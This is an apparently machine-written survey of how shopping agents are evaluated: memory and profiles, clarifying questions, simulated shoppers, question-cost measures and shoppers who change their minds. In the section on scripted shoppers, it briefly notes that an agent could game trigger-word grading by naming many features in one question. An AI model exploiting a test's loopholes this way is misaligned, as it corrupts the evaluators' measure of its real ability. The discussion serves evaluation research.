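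*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers a useful way to record how the agent should treat each stored preference. Its benchmark labels each one ignore, support or dominate. For the jacket, size M would dominate, since no other size will do. Her liking for hoods would support the choice between otherwise suitable jackets, and the agent should ignore her favourite brand of cat food. *MemCalib* (2026) similarly scores each stored fact for over-use and under-use separately, so if an agent demands a hood but forgets the size, the two errors don't cancel out in an average.

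All of these labels assume that the stored facts are right. An agent that keeps its own notes can also make mistakes when it writes them, for example by recording that the woman wears size L after she buys a jacket for her brother. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents formed their own memories from harmless interactions and drew overly broad conclusions from them. Supplying a finished profile will not reveal this problem, so a builder who wants to test for it has to let the agent handle the earlier purchases as well.

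### Preferences in old conversations

*Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a shopper's preferences in a long chat history. The researchers, from Alibaba's international business, started with 1.3 million products from the shopping site Lazada. For each task, a language model wrote a conversation in which the shopper discusses a product with an assistant and confirms which features matter. The researchers then placed this conversation among unrelated chats about things like recipes and birthday plans. A full history averages 56 conversations and 106,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel.

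The request gives only the type of product, so an agent can succeed only by luck without the history. Half of the 200 test tasks ask for a single product and involve about two preferences on average. The other half ask for several products, with a voucher and a budget, and involve between five and six preferences on average.

In the standard version, the agent searches the shopper's history and lists their preferences, then shops using that list. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with less help and with more help than this.

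| How GPT-5 worked | One product | Several products | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and shopping in one stage | 73% | 32% | 52.5% |
| Recall first, then shopping | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |
| The same, but told which preferences were wrong or missing | 80% | 60% | 70.0% |
| Given the relevant conversations | 85% | 73% | 79.0% |

Almost all of the improvement from splitting the work into two stages came on tasks with several products. The two-point gain on single-product tasks is only two tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance. These results give little reason to separate the stages for an agent that buys one product at a time.

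The last row is the most useful for diagnosing failures. GPT-5's success rate rose by 14.5 points when it received the right conversations, so failing to find or recognise preferences accounts for roughly two fifths of its failures in the standard version. The rest remained even with those conversations. Finding preferences may be harder outside the benchmark, where a shopper is unlikely to have stated everything she wants from a product in one earlier conversation.

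An invented preference can misdirect the rest of the run. GPT-5 searched the history at the start of every run and had usually moved on to products by the third turn. Suppose it looks for the woman's views on jackets and finds the snippet "I was thinking about a down jacket". If it doesn't open the conversation, it misses the next line, where she decides against down because feathers make her sneeze. It notes that she prefers down and searches for down rain jackets, so every result is wrong for her. It then opens the product pages to check that the filling is down. This check can't reveal the mistake, and nothing in the results prompts the agent to go back to the history.

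Yu and colleagues used a language model to sort 69 of GPT-5's failed runs by cause. In 27, the agent claimed that a product had some feature without checking, often because the title suggested it. In 11, it combined products from different shops, which made the voucher invalid, and in nine it recommended several products when the task called for one. In eight, it made up or mixed up product details, in seven it invented a preference, and in seven it left out a tool call.

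By this list, memory caused at most about a fifth of the failures, half the share implied by the run in which the agent had the right conversations. That run is probably the better guide because it changes what the agent knows and measures the effect, whereas the sorting depends on a model's reading of each transcript. If an agent never learned that the shopper wanted a quiet humidifier and recommended one without checking the noise level, the model might well have classed that as an unchecked feature rather than a memory failure.

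A builder can avoid some of this guesswork by having the agent list the preferences it has found so far before it starts searching for products. A grader can then compare the list with the answer key. Yu and colleagues did this in the standard version, and GPT-5 recovered 82% of the preferences for single products but only 66% for several products.

### Shopper types

Some tests give the agent a type of customer to serve. *ShopperBench* (Ling, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapted WebShop tasks to ten types, such as the "Price-Conscious Planner" and the "Trend-Seeking Explorer". The Amazon team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 240 tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention the shopper's type, the second described it, and the third was meant to add rules for serving it. A language model judged how closely the agent's behaviour matched the type.

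| Instructions | Task success | Fidelity to the type |
|---|---|---|
| No type | 0.640 | 0.719 |
| Type described | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| Type with rules | 0.631 | 0.762 |

The results don't support the fundamental trade-off that Ling and colleagues see, in which an agent that follows the shopper's type more closely completes fewer tasks. The largest difference in success is 0.016, or about four tasks out of 240. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, each success score has a standard error of about 0.031, and the difference between two independent scores has one of about 0.044. Because all three versions used the same tasks, the standard error of the difference may be smaller, but Ling and colleagues report no significance test. The agent with rules also had the highest fidelity and yet succeeded slightly more often than the one with only a description, which doesn't fit a trade-off. The gain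 in fidelity, 0.043, is itself only about the size of one standard error.

The instructions also make the comparison hard to interpret. According to the paper's main text, the second version contains no rules and the third adds them, but the printed prompts appear to be the reverse. The second has rules for each type of shopper, including permission to exceed the budget by 20% for quality-focused shoppers and 15% for brand-loyal ones. The third has mostly general rules and treats the budget as a hard constraint. Even the first version reveals something about the shopper, because the simulated customer talks and behaves according to type.

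The second prompt also ranks the type's preferences above the shopper's stated wishes. An agent following it could class the woman in the jacket example as quality-focused and offer her a $96 jacket after she had set a limit of $80. The judge might reward this as fidelity, but she would have good reason to complain. Grading by type measures how well the agent matches a stereotype that individual customers often don't fit, though a type can be a reasonable starting point when the agent knows nothing else about a customer.

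The averages also don't show how much results differed between shopper types. When the agent had a description of the shopper's type, success rose from 0.707 to 0.840 on the 25 tasks for environmentally conscious shoppers but fell from 0.626 to 0.532 on the 37 tasks for brand-loyal shoppers. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and one type has only a single task. A larger test with equal groups might show that personalisation helps some shoppers and hinders others.

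### Personal history in longer conversations

*Personalization Matters* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) appears to show a large benefit from personal information. The researchers built 327 shopping conversations from the reviews of active Amazon customers. GPT-4o summarised each customer's reviews into a profile, which a language model used to write the customer's side of a conversation about one product. The researchers left out the customer's review of that product because it would have given away the answer.

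Five versions of a shopping assistant then answered the same customer messages, and GPT-4o graded each whole conversation from 1 to 5. The full system averaged 4.82 and the baseline 3.74. But the baseline had no access to the product catalogue, the record of earlier turns or the customer's reviews. After five turns about mattresses, it told one customer that it had no history to refer to. Much of the gap therefore reflects the baseline's lack of basic shopping tools.

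Removing only the customer's past reviews from the full system lowered its average score by 0.06 points, to 4.76. This small drop may understate the value of personal history, because the customer's messages came from a profile based on the same reviews and already expressed many of the preferences the agent could have found there. ShopSimulator avoids this problem by removing such facts from the request.

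The grading may also have hidden a larger effect. All five versions scored a perfect 5.00 for consistent tone, which raised every average without distinguishing between the versions. The other scores were also close to the maximum for every version except the baseline. Five volunteers who tried the systems themselves rated them further apart, giving the full system an average of 4.60 and the one without reviews 3.80. That is encouraging, but with five people the gap is only four rating points in total.

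Using the same customer messages for every version makes the comparison fair, but it also means the customer can't react. If the agent recommends the ideal mattress in the second turn, she carries on asking questions as before, and if it ignores a preference, she doesn't object. This design is better suited to comparing how well agents take earlier statements into account than to finding out whether customers get what they need sooner.

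### Running each task four times

None of these benchmarks fully separates using a profile well from finding the product some other way. A builder can do so by running each task four times and changing only the profile. For the rain jacket, the runs might look like this:

| Run | What the profile contains | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | Nothing | Asks for her size, then finds a suitable jacket |
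| Right profile | Size M, likes hoods | Uses both facts and doesn't ask for her size |
| Irrelevant profile | Her phone model and favourite cat food | Acts as it does with no profile |
| Contradicted profile | Size M, likes hoods, usually spends $150 on a jacket | Keeps to the $80 limit in her request |

Every run uses the same opening message, catalogue, step limit and simulated shopper. In any run, the shopper gives her size if the agent asks. If she didn't, an agent without a profile would nearly always fail, and an irrelevant profile could hardly make it do worse.

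Comparing the first two runs shows what the profile adds. The profile may raise the success rate or reduce the number of questions the agent asks, so evaluators should report both. If an agent often picks the right size without a profile and without asking, the task reveals the answer, perhaps because the only suitable jacket comes in one size. The task's author should then fix the task or drop it.

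The run without a profile can also show that a memory system isn't helping. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared four memory systems with an agent that had no memory, to test whether they learned how a user likes to be helped. The systems that retrieved stored passages did no better than the agent without memory. One that kept notes in files did better, but it still applied preferences where they didn't belong.

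The irrelevant profile tests for that second fault. Its entries should have no bearing on the purchase. Another customer's size would not be suitable, because the agent would have no reason to doubt it and could reasonably act on it. A harder version keeps the woman's real profile but makes the jacket a present for her brother, so her own size no longer matters.

The contradicted profile differs from the correct one by a single line, so if success falls, that line is the likely cause. The contradiction should concern something in the opening message, because the agent then has the information it needs to resolve it. An agent that offers a $120 jacket has followed the shopper's habits instead of her request. In some cases, though, a good agent would mention the conflict before going ahead. If her profile lists a latex allergy and she asks for a jacket with latex seals, the agent should mention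 the allergy. The task's author has to decide in advance which contradictions the agent should ask about, and should report those tasks separately.

If the budget allows, a fifth run can state the shopper's size and preference for hoods in the opening message, to show how much worse the agent does when it has to get the same facts from a profile.

Because the runs share their tasks, the builder should compare results task by task. The builder should also repeat each run several times to see how much an agent varies by chance. Detecting small differences takes many tasks. If one task in five changes its outcome between two runs, the test needs about 600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate. With 240 tasks, as in ShopperBench, the difference would have to be about eight points for the same chance of detection.

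## Testing whether the agent asks the right questions

To test an agent's questions, a builder needs tasks that the agent can't reliably solve without asking. The usual method is to leave a requirement out of the opening message and the profile, and have the simulated shopper reveal it only in answer to a suitable question. In the jacket example, the requirements for colour, packing and seller are hidden in this way.

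An agent doesn't always need to ask about a hidden requirement. If every waterproof jacket in the shop folds into its own pocket, an agent that never asks about packing will still choose correctly. The agent can also skip the question if it can guess the answer, as when the shopper wants a micro-USB charger and the hidden requirement is that it uses USB. A test builder can check for this by counting the products that meet all the requirements the agent already knows. If 20 jackets do, and only one of them also meets the three hidden requirements, an agent that guesses without asking will be right about one time in 20. If only one jacket meets the known requirements, the agent can find it by searching, so the task doesn't test whether it asks.

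ChatShop, the 2024 extension of WebShop to dialogue, was an early benchmark of this kind, with 1,500 tasks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) also adapted WebShop, but withheld much more information from the agent. They cut each instruction down to a short request, such as "Find me milks & creams," and gave the remaining details to a shopper played by GPT-5.5. In this example, those details were the dietary requirements, package size and price limit. The researchers withheld about seven requirements per task on average, and discarded 19 candidate tasks because the short request still contained a withheld value.

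### A script or a language model as the shopper

EComAgentBench uses a scripted shopper. Its charger task has two entries:

| Hidden requirement | Trigger words | Fixed answer, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of at least 3.5 | rating, reviews, stars, average rating, score, feedback, rated | Wants good feedback, at least 3.5 stars |
| USB connectivity | connectivity, connectivity technology, connection, plug, interface, port, cable | Needs USB, to fit adapters already at home |

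A script always gives the same answer to the same question, so if one agent learns about the rating and another doesn't, the difference comes from what they asked. Du and colleagues chose a script for this reason, since a language model in its place would add errors of its own and might behave differently after an update.

But a script can miss a good question because of its wording. Du and colleagues audited 651 questions that clearly targeted a still-hidden requirement, and 24 of them (3.7%) failed to trigger the answer. The share of tasks affected is probably smaller, because the agent can rephrase and try again. The audit did not cover the opposite fault, in which a question about something else happens to contain a trigger word. GPT-5.4 obtained the minimum rating this way when it asked about charging a phone upright. An agent might exploit this fault by naming a dozen features in one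 question.

A script may also lack an answer to a question any real shopper could answer, such as whether the charger has to be black.

A shopper played by a language model copes better with such questions and with unusual wording. Its main weakness is that it may say too much, so it needs a strict disclosure rule. The rule that Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated shopper comes to this:

- Answer only what the assistant asks, with one fact per question.
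- If one question asks for several things, give exactly those.
- If the assistant merely remarks that it needs something, ask what it wants to know and reveal nothing.
- For a requirement that isn't on your list, say you have no preference.
- Don't approve choices or suggest next steps unless the assistant asks.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the model may not obey these instructions. ShopSimulator's shopper, played by a Qwen3 model, has similar instructions, but its refusals to buy too early hint to the agent that something is missing. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would have noticed on its own.

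Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to check Claude 4 Sonnet's failed runs for mistakes by the shopper, and it attributed under 8% of the failures to such mistakes. In those runs, the shopper had added a wish that wasn't part of its goal, misstated one that was, or failed to answer a question about a key requirement. This figure can't be compared with the 3.7% for EComAgentBench, which is a share of questions rather than failed runs. Checking only failed runs also misses runs in which the agent succeeded because the shopper revealed too much.

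| | Script with trigger words | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same question, same answer | Answers can vary between runs and model versions |
| Naturalness | Stock replies, even to sensible questions | Understands paraphrases and follow-up questions |
| Leakage | A trigger word can release an answer by accident | The model may volunteer facts |
| Measured faults | 3.7% of well-aimed questions got no answer | Shopper blamed for under 8% of failed runs |

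The script is usually the safer choice for comparing two agents, provided someone reads a sample of the questions it failed to recognise. A builder could also combine the two, using a language model to decide which hidden requirement a question is about and a script to supply the fixed answer. This prevents the model from inventing preferences. It can still misjudge a question, but a person can check its decisions against the log.

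### How simulated shoppers differ from people

Neither kind of simulated shopper behaves quite like a real one. The best evidence comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents handle orders, returns and flight bookings while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the benchmark's 165 tasks to 451 people and compared them with 31 simulated users. They scored how closely the simulated users resembled the people on a scale from 0 to 100, combining writing style, how users give information, clarification, reactions to mistakes, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

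The simulated customers were more cooperative than real people and varied less. They tended to give complete information early, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four models trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found consistent differences between simulated and human users.

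Early disclosure is the most serious of these differences when testing whether an agent asks the right questions. If the shopper states everything at the start, an agent that seldom asks looks better than it is. A strict disclosure rule prevents this but may make the shopper withhold more than a real person would. Most people who hear that the assistant still needs their size will give it rather than ask what the assistant needs from them.

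The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That gap is as large as many of the differences benchmarks report between agents.

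They then gave 18 of the tasks to people, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never solved with a simulated customer to tasks it always solved. This selection made the simulated average 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the overall error was only about five points, but the errors at some levels were much larger. On tasks the agent had never solved in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks it had solved 60% of the time, with 39.0%. Some of this is probably chance, since the agent can fail a task in all five simulated runs through bad luck, and three tasks per level is very few.

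The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. A test with a single simulated shopper would not reveal such a gap.

These were customer-service tasks, and people may behave differently when shopping. Still, a builder should have at least a few dozen people attempt a sample of the shopping tasks before relying on a simulated shopper.

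### Why finding the product doesn't show good asking

The seven models tested on EComAgentBench differed greatly in how they asked questions. In the table, the position of the first question runs from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end. The last column is the share of items satisfied among those that the shopper reveals only when asked.

| Model | Questions per task | Position of first question | Searches per task | Hidden items satisfied |
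|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 7.1 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 16.8 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 7.6 | 64.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 14.6 | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 60.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 15.3 | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 0.42 | 6.8 | 45.4% |

GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task, almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 asked in at most a fifth of tasks, typically about halfway through, and searched more than twice as much. Yet the two models satisfied almost the same share of hidden items.

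Claude can't have learned most of those requirements from the shopper. Each task has two on average, so even if Claude had learned both every time it asked, that would account for only about 20 of its 68.6 points. The rest came mostly from finding the target product through other clues.

Even the wrong products satisfied many hidden items. Assuming two hidden items per task, Claude's wrong recommendations satisfied roughly 42% of them and GPT-5.4's about 46%. The difference is small, even though one model asked almost four questions per task and the other hardly any. The comparison is rough because the two models failed on different tasks, but the result is not surprising. Many chargers have at least 3.5 stars, so an agent will often meet that requirement by accident. Many of these tasks therefore seem not to need a question.

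### Measuring the questions themselves

A better test scores what the agent asked and what it learned. Suppose one agent sends the woman buying the jacket three separate messages asking for her size, price limit and preferred colour, although her size is on file and she has already given the limit. Another agent sends one message asking about colour, packing and the seller.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
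|---|---|---|
| Withheld requirements learned | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Needed facts per question | 0.33 | 1 |
| Needless or repeated questions | 2 | 0 |
| Messages the shopper has to answer | 3 | 1 |

If the evaluator counted only messages, an agent could improve its score by packing ten questions into one message, so it is best to report both the number of messages and the number of separate questions.

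The share of withheld requirements that the agent learns is probably the most useful of these measures. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on the shopping tasks with no limit on questions. On average, the models sent 1.28 messages containing questions per task and learned 31.1% of what the shopper was withholding, or a little over two facts out of seven. Asking too little was therefore a bigger problem than asking too much. The program that counted the facts looked for exact values, and in a sample of 30 sessions it found 69 of the 73 facts the shopper had disclosed.

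These counts don't show whether the answers improved the purchase, but the evaluator can test that by running the same tasks with questions disabled. The scores below are WebShop partial-credit scores, from 0 to 100, for five of the eight models, plus the average for all eight.

| Model | No questions | At most one message | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
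| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 39 | 42 |
| Grok-4.6 | 7 | 41 | 38 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Average of eight models | 23 | 38 | 39 |

Letting agents ask questions raised the average by 16.4 points, and 93% of that gain came from a single message, because one message often asks about several requirements at once. Llama-4 Maverick gained nothing, and it sent only about one question for every five tasks.

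Grok-4.6's gain is harder to interpret. It scored 7 when it couldn't ask questions, while the other models scored between 23 and 29, which suggests that it performed unusually badly under the ban rather than that it made unusually good use of the answers. A third run, in which the opening message contains every requirement, would show the most that perfect questions could achieve. The evaluator could then report how much of the possible gain the agent obtained by asking.

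### What a question costs the shopper

Each question takes some of the shopper's time, and a pointless one is more annoying than a useful one. Zhang and colleagues try to capture this with a cost for every message that contains an optional question:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r* is how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. An LLM judge gives both scores. For *v*, the judge gets the conversation up to the question but not the shopper's reply, so a lucky answer can't make a poor question look good. *v* can be at most 3 if the agent could have found the answer on a product page, and at most 2 if the question only repeats what the shopper has said.

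If the agent asks the woman whether her jacket needs to fold into a bag, with *r* = 18 and *v* = 9, the penalty is 1.2. If it asks her whether a particular jacket folds, which the product page states, *v* might be 3 and the penalty 1.8. An episode's total penalty is the sum over all such messages.

In a test of the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators chose the one that scored higher on the measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. Their choices agreed with the value score alone almost as often (73.6%), but with the reading score alone only 57.3% of the time, so needless questions seem to matter more than clumsy ones. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and the researchers had selected pairs whose scores on the measure clearly differed.

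The judge model needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which matched the annotators on 90% of comparisons of question value. Grok-4.6, given the same instructions, matched them on only 77%. The researchers had developed those instructions with GPT-5.6 Sol, so another judge may need its own.

An agent that avoids needless questions may also stop asking necessary ones. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that reviewed each question before sending it and blocked those that seemed redundant. Across customer service and shopping tasks, its questions became more valuable on average. On the shopping tasks, though, it learned only 22.6% of the withheld requirements, while an agent with the same question limits but no review learned 28.3%.

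The review had wrongly treated the options on product pages as the shopper's preferences. A page may list every waist size from 28 to 40, but not which one the shopper wears. Nearly 95% of the blocked questions were about something the shopper was withholding. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, three GPT models' average score on the shopping tasks rose from 40.0 to 45.2, even though the agents would have rated lower on the value of their questions alone.

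In ShopSimulator, too, Claude 4 Sonnet's main questioning error was failing to ask for missing information. It also sometimes asked for confirmation of facts it already had.

### How many questions to allow

Most benchmarks cap the number of questions an agent can ask, and the cap can affect the results. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on shopping and three kinds of customer service. With a limit of one message, the burden on the user fell by 73% and the agents scored 86% as high as they did with no limit. But they would have earned much of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49% of the improvement due to asking, compared with 80% under a limit of three messages.

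A message limit can also lead agents to ask more questions. On the shopping tasks, agents limited to three messages placed about 10% more burden on the user than agents with no limit. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which told the agents how many questions they could ask. A builder who wants to see how an agent normally behaves should therefore enforce the limit without announcing it.

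Another way to choose a limit is to measure the search results after every round of questions. *ProductAgent* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that summarises the features of the products it has found, then asks questions to narrow them down. Such an agent might ask whether a jacket needs to fold away if half of the candidates do, but not if all of them do. Its benchmark, PROCLARE, pairs the agent with a shopper played by a language model. Across 2,000 automatically generated sessions, the search results improved with each round.

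This is consistent with the finding that one message achieves most of the gain on WebShop, because better search results don't always lead to a better purchase. But it doesn't show that the agent chose its questions well. Any new fact about the shopper's needs should improve a search, so even mediocre questions might produce a rising curve. A useful comparison would be an agent that asks about features at random. If the random agent's results improved just as quickly, the choice of questions would add nothing.

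The right limit on questions also depends on how much the shopper volunteers. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 customer-service tasks. When the customer revealed only what the agent asked for, limiting the agent to one question lowered its score from 78 to 58. With the benchmarks' original instructions, which made the customer more forthcoming, the same limit lowered it only from 88 to 86. Nobody yet knows which customer is more realistic, so it makes sense to test with both and report the scores separately.

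## Testing whether the agent keeps up when the shopper's needs change

Tests of how well an agent asks questions usually keep the shopper's requirements fixed throughout the episode. Real shoppers change their minds, for example by lowering their budget after seeing prices or rejecting a product for a reason they hadn't thought to mention. Such a conversation can't be graded against a single list of requirements, because the right product may change before it ends.

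Suppose the agent has recommended the navy rain jacket at $76, and the woman replies that she also needs boots, so the jacket must now cost less than $70. The agent had earlier passed over another model that costs $84 in navy and $69 in grey.

| Jacket | Limit of $80 | Limit of $70 | Limit of $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, $76 | Best choice | Too expensive | Suitable |
| Other model in navy, $84 | Too expensive | Too expensive | Suitable |
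| Other model in grey, $69 | Suitable, but not her colour | Best choice so far | Suitable, but not her colour |

With the lower limit, the agent has to drop the jacket it recommended and reconsider one it rejected. It should also search again, since there may be a navy jacket under $70 that it hasn't seen. If she raises the limit to $90 instead, the old results may be incomplete, because the agent had no reason to look at jackets over $80. In both cases, the agent has to recheck every conclusion it based on the old limit.

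RealWorldShop, the benchmark from JD.com and its university partners, includes this kind of change and three others. The shopper may override an old preference, for example by asking for a jacket without a hood because she will wear it under a helmet. She may reject a recommendation because the fabric rustles, which gives the agent a new requirement as well as one product to avoid. Or she may change one item in a set, for example by switching to a grey jacket when she is also buying matching trousers, so that the trousers have to change too.

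### How RealWorldShop plans a session

Yang and colleagues collected 3.28 million physical products from a large shopping site into a fixed catalogue. They wrote about 1,200 shopping scenarios and more than 2,000 user profiles. The agent sees only part of each profile, mainly the shopper's background and broad preferences. The hidden part contains the shopper's unstated goals and constraints, as well as later changes of mind and rejections. A session plan sets when each of these is revealed.

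In one published profile, a father asks for better lighting in his child's study. If the agent asks about installation, he says the ceiling has a 75 mm opening and he can't cut a new one.

Kimi K2.6 plays the shopper. Before each message, the simulator chooses an action, such as updating a constraint, rejecting a product or ending the session, then Kimi writes a message to match. The tester therefore knows which change the shopper was supposed to make and when. In a check using 200 profiles, 94% of the messages matched the intended action. The simulator scored lower, at 88%, for not revealing hidden goals too early, so some vague requests were probably easier than intended.

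A session can end in three ways:

- **Success:** the shopper reaches a purchase decision that the catalogue supports.
- **Early exit:** the shopper leaves without deciding.
- **Turn limit:** the agent has replied 30 times without reaching a decision.

Separating the last two is useful because an agent that drives shoppers away needs different fixes from one that never finishes comparing products. On average across the seven general-purpose models, 54% of sessions succeeded and the shopper left early in 26%. The remaining 20% presumably reached the turn limit or ended in a decision that the judge did not count as a success.

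### Good replies in unsuccessful sessions

GPT-5 scored 1.45 out of 2 for its replies but 1.20 for whole sessions. Five specialised shopping systems showed a similar gap, averaging 1.14 for replies and 0.90 for sessions. This gap is not a good way to rank agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller gap than GPT-5 (0.15 against 0.25) because its replies were also poor, and it succeeded in only 38% of sessions, compared with 71% for GPT-5. An agent could close the gap by writing worse replies, so testers should report both scores rather than the difference.

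Average success varied by type of session. It was 72% when the shopper clearly asked for a single item, 57% when that request was vague, and 48% when the agent had to re-plan a bundle. However, the 72% and the 48% come from different ways of sorting the sessions, one by what the shopper wants and the other by what happens in the conversation. The gap between them therefore reflects both the effect of buying a bundle instead of a single item and the effect of changing that bundle.

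Results for Qwen3.5-27B suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the bundle itself. The model succeeded in 63% of sessions where the shopper clearly requested a bundle, 50% where the request was vague, and 54% where it had to re-plan a bundle. Compared with the re-planning sessions, it did slightly worse when the shopper rejected a recommendation (50%) or overrode an old preference (51%).

One failed conversation shows that an agent can acknowledge a change without acting on it. The agent suggests a spotlight that needs an 85 mm opening, and the shopper says his opening is only 75 mm. The agent replies that it understands, then recommends the same spotlight because it is brighter. A test that checked only for an acknowledgement would pass this reply.

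Kimi K2.6 simulated the shopper and was also one of the seven models tested, so it may have had the same advantage as a model tested on tasks it wrote. It came second, with a 67% success rate. Running the same sessions with a different model in that role would show whether its rank depends on having simulated the shopper.

### Why shoppers abandon a session

Yang and colleagues compared abandoned shopping sessions with the rest. The average score for state tracking, which means remembering what the shopper has said and rejected, was 0.23 in abandoned sessions and 0.98 in the others. Clarification scores differed less, at 1.25 and 1.43. They conclude that shoppers leave mainly because agents lose track of their needs, rather than because agents ask too few questions.

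That may be true, but the comparison only groups sessions by how they ended, so something else may have caused both the forgetting and the exit. For example, a vague request for several items is harder to track and gives the shopper more reasons to give up. Temperament also matters: impatient, sceptical or hurried shoppers left 27% to 32% of sessions, while more tolerant shoppers left 12% to 19%. Tolerant shoppers also give an agent more time to correct a mistake.

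The judge's input also includes the reason each session ended. When the shopper walked out, this may bias the judge towards finding something the agent forgot. The judge's scores broadly matched those of human annotators, but people who know the ending could be biased in the same way.

The link between forgetting and leaving partly reflects how the researchers expected shoppers to behave. Their instructions for the simulated shopper tell Kimi to react to a forgotten constraint according to the shopper's patience, and allow impatient shoppers to leave after repeated failures.

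In sessions labelled in advance as likely to end early, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.51 for state tracking, compared with 0.58 across all sessions. This gap is much smaller than the earlier one between 0.98 and 0.23. Some difference between the two comparisons is expected, since many of the sessions labelled as risky did not end early. Still, the earlier gap probably overstates how much forgetting contributes to exits.

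A tester can keep hindsight from influencing the judge by deleting the shopper's final message and the reason for termination before grading. To test directly what makes the shopper leave, the tester can copy a conversation just after the woman lowers her limit to $70 and continue it in three ways. The agent can offer a jacket under $70, offer the $76 jacket again, or ask for her size, which is on file. If the simulated shopper leaves more often after the $76 offer than after the question about size, forgetting her limit does more harm than asking a needless question, at least with this shopper.

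Some of these measurements don't need a judge. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) uses a program to check the basket after every turn and record whether the shopper left or ran out of turns. The program also tracks when the shopper first asked for each item, so it doesn't penalise a search in turn 2 for missing something she first mentions in turn 9. The shoppers can put off a decision and return to it, but the target basket never changes, so a tester would have to add changes of mind.

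Simulated customers may also leave too rarely. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At selected points, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up the purchase. Choosing a matchmaking service is very different from choosing a jacket, but the finding is a reason to use early-exit rates to compare agents rather than to predict how many customers a shop will lose.

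### Separating the change from the longer conversation

When users change their minds, the conversation usually gets longer, so an agent may fail because of the length rather than the change. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, separated these two causes using tasks with automatic graders, such as coding, maths and database queries. They presented the same final tasks to Qwen3.5-122B in three ways.

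| How the user gave the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| All at once | 0.778 |
| All at once, then messages confirming that nothing had changed | 0.734 |
| Through additions, replacements and withdrawals, over the same number of turns | 0.469 |

Length alone made little difference. But the user's changes of mind may not explain all of the large fall in the last row, because the user also gave some information gradually. To separate these effects, a tester would need another version in which the user adds requirements one by one and never takes any back.

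Stronger models are affected too. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% when the user revealed, revised and switched tasks over six changes. On software tasks, its accuracy fell less, from 86% to 80%.

Adding requirements may do less harm than replacing them. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on shopping, travel and other websites. For 30 tasks, it compared giving all the requirements at the start with adding some along the way. Across the five models, adding requirements along the way raised the score in 32% of cases, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. None of these tasks replaced an earlier requirement, so the agent had no outdated instruction to follow by mistake.

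On the full set of 181 tasks, which also included replacements, the models succeeded between 28% and 43% of the time. Some changes were conditional. In the jacket example, the woman might say that grey is fine if navy costs over $10 more, and the agent would have to compare the prices to find out which colour she wants. In one failure, an agent worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but chose a more expensive one.

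An LLM judge also checked whether each agent reacted suitably in the few actions after a change. All five models did so about two thirds of the time, but a suitable reaction only weakly predicted how well the agent met the revised requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 68% of them after a suitable reaction and 63% after an unsuitable one. A test should therefore check the agent's final choice of product as well as its reaction to the change.

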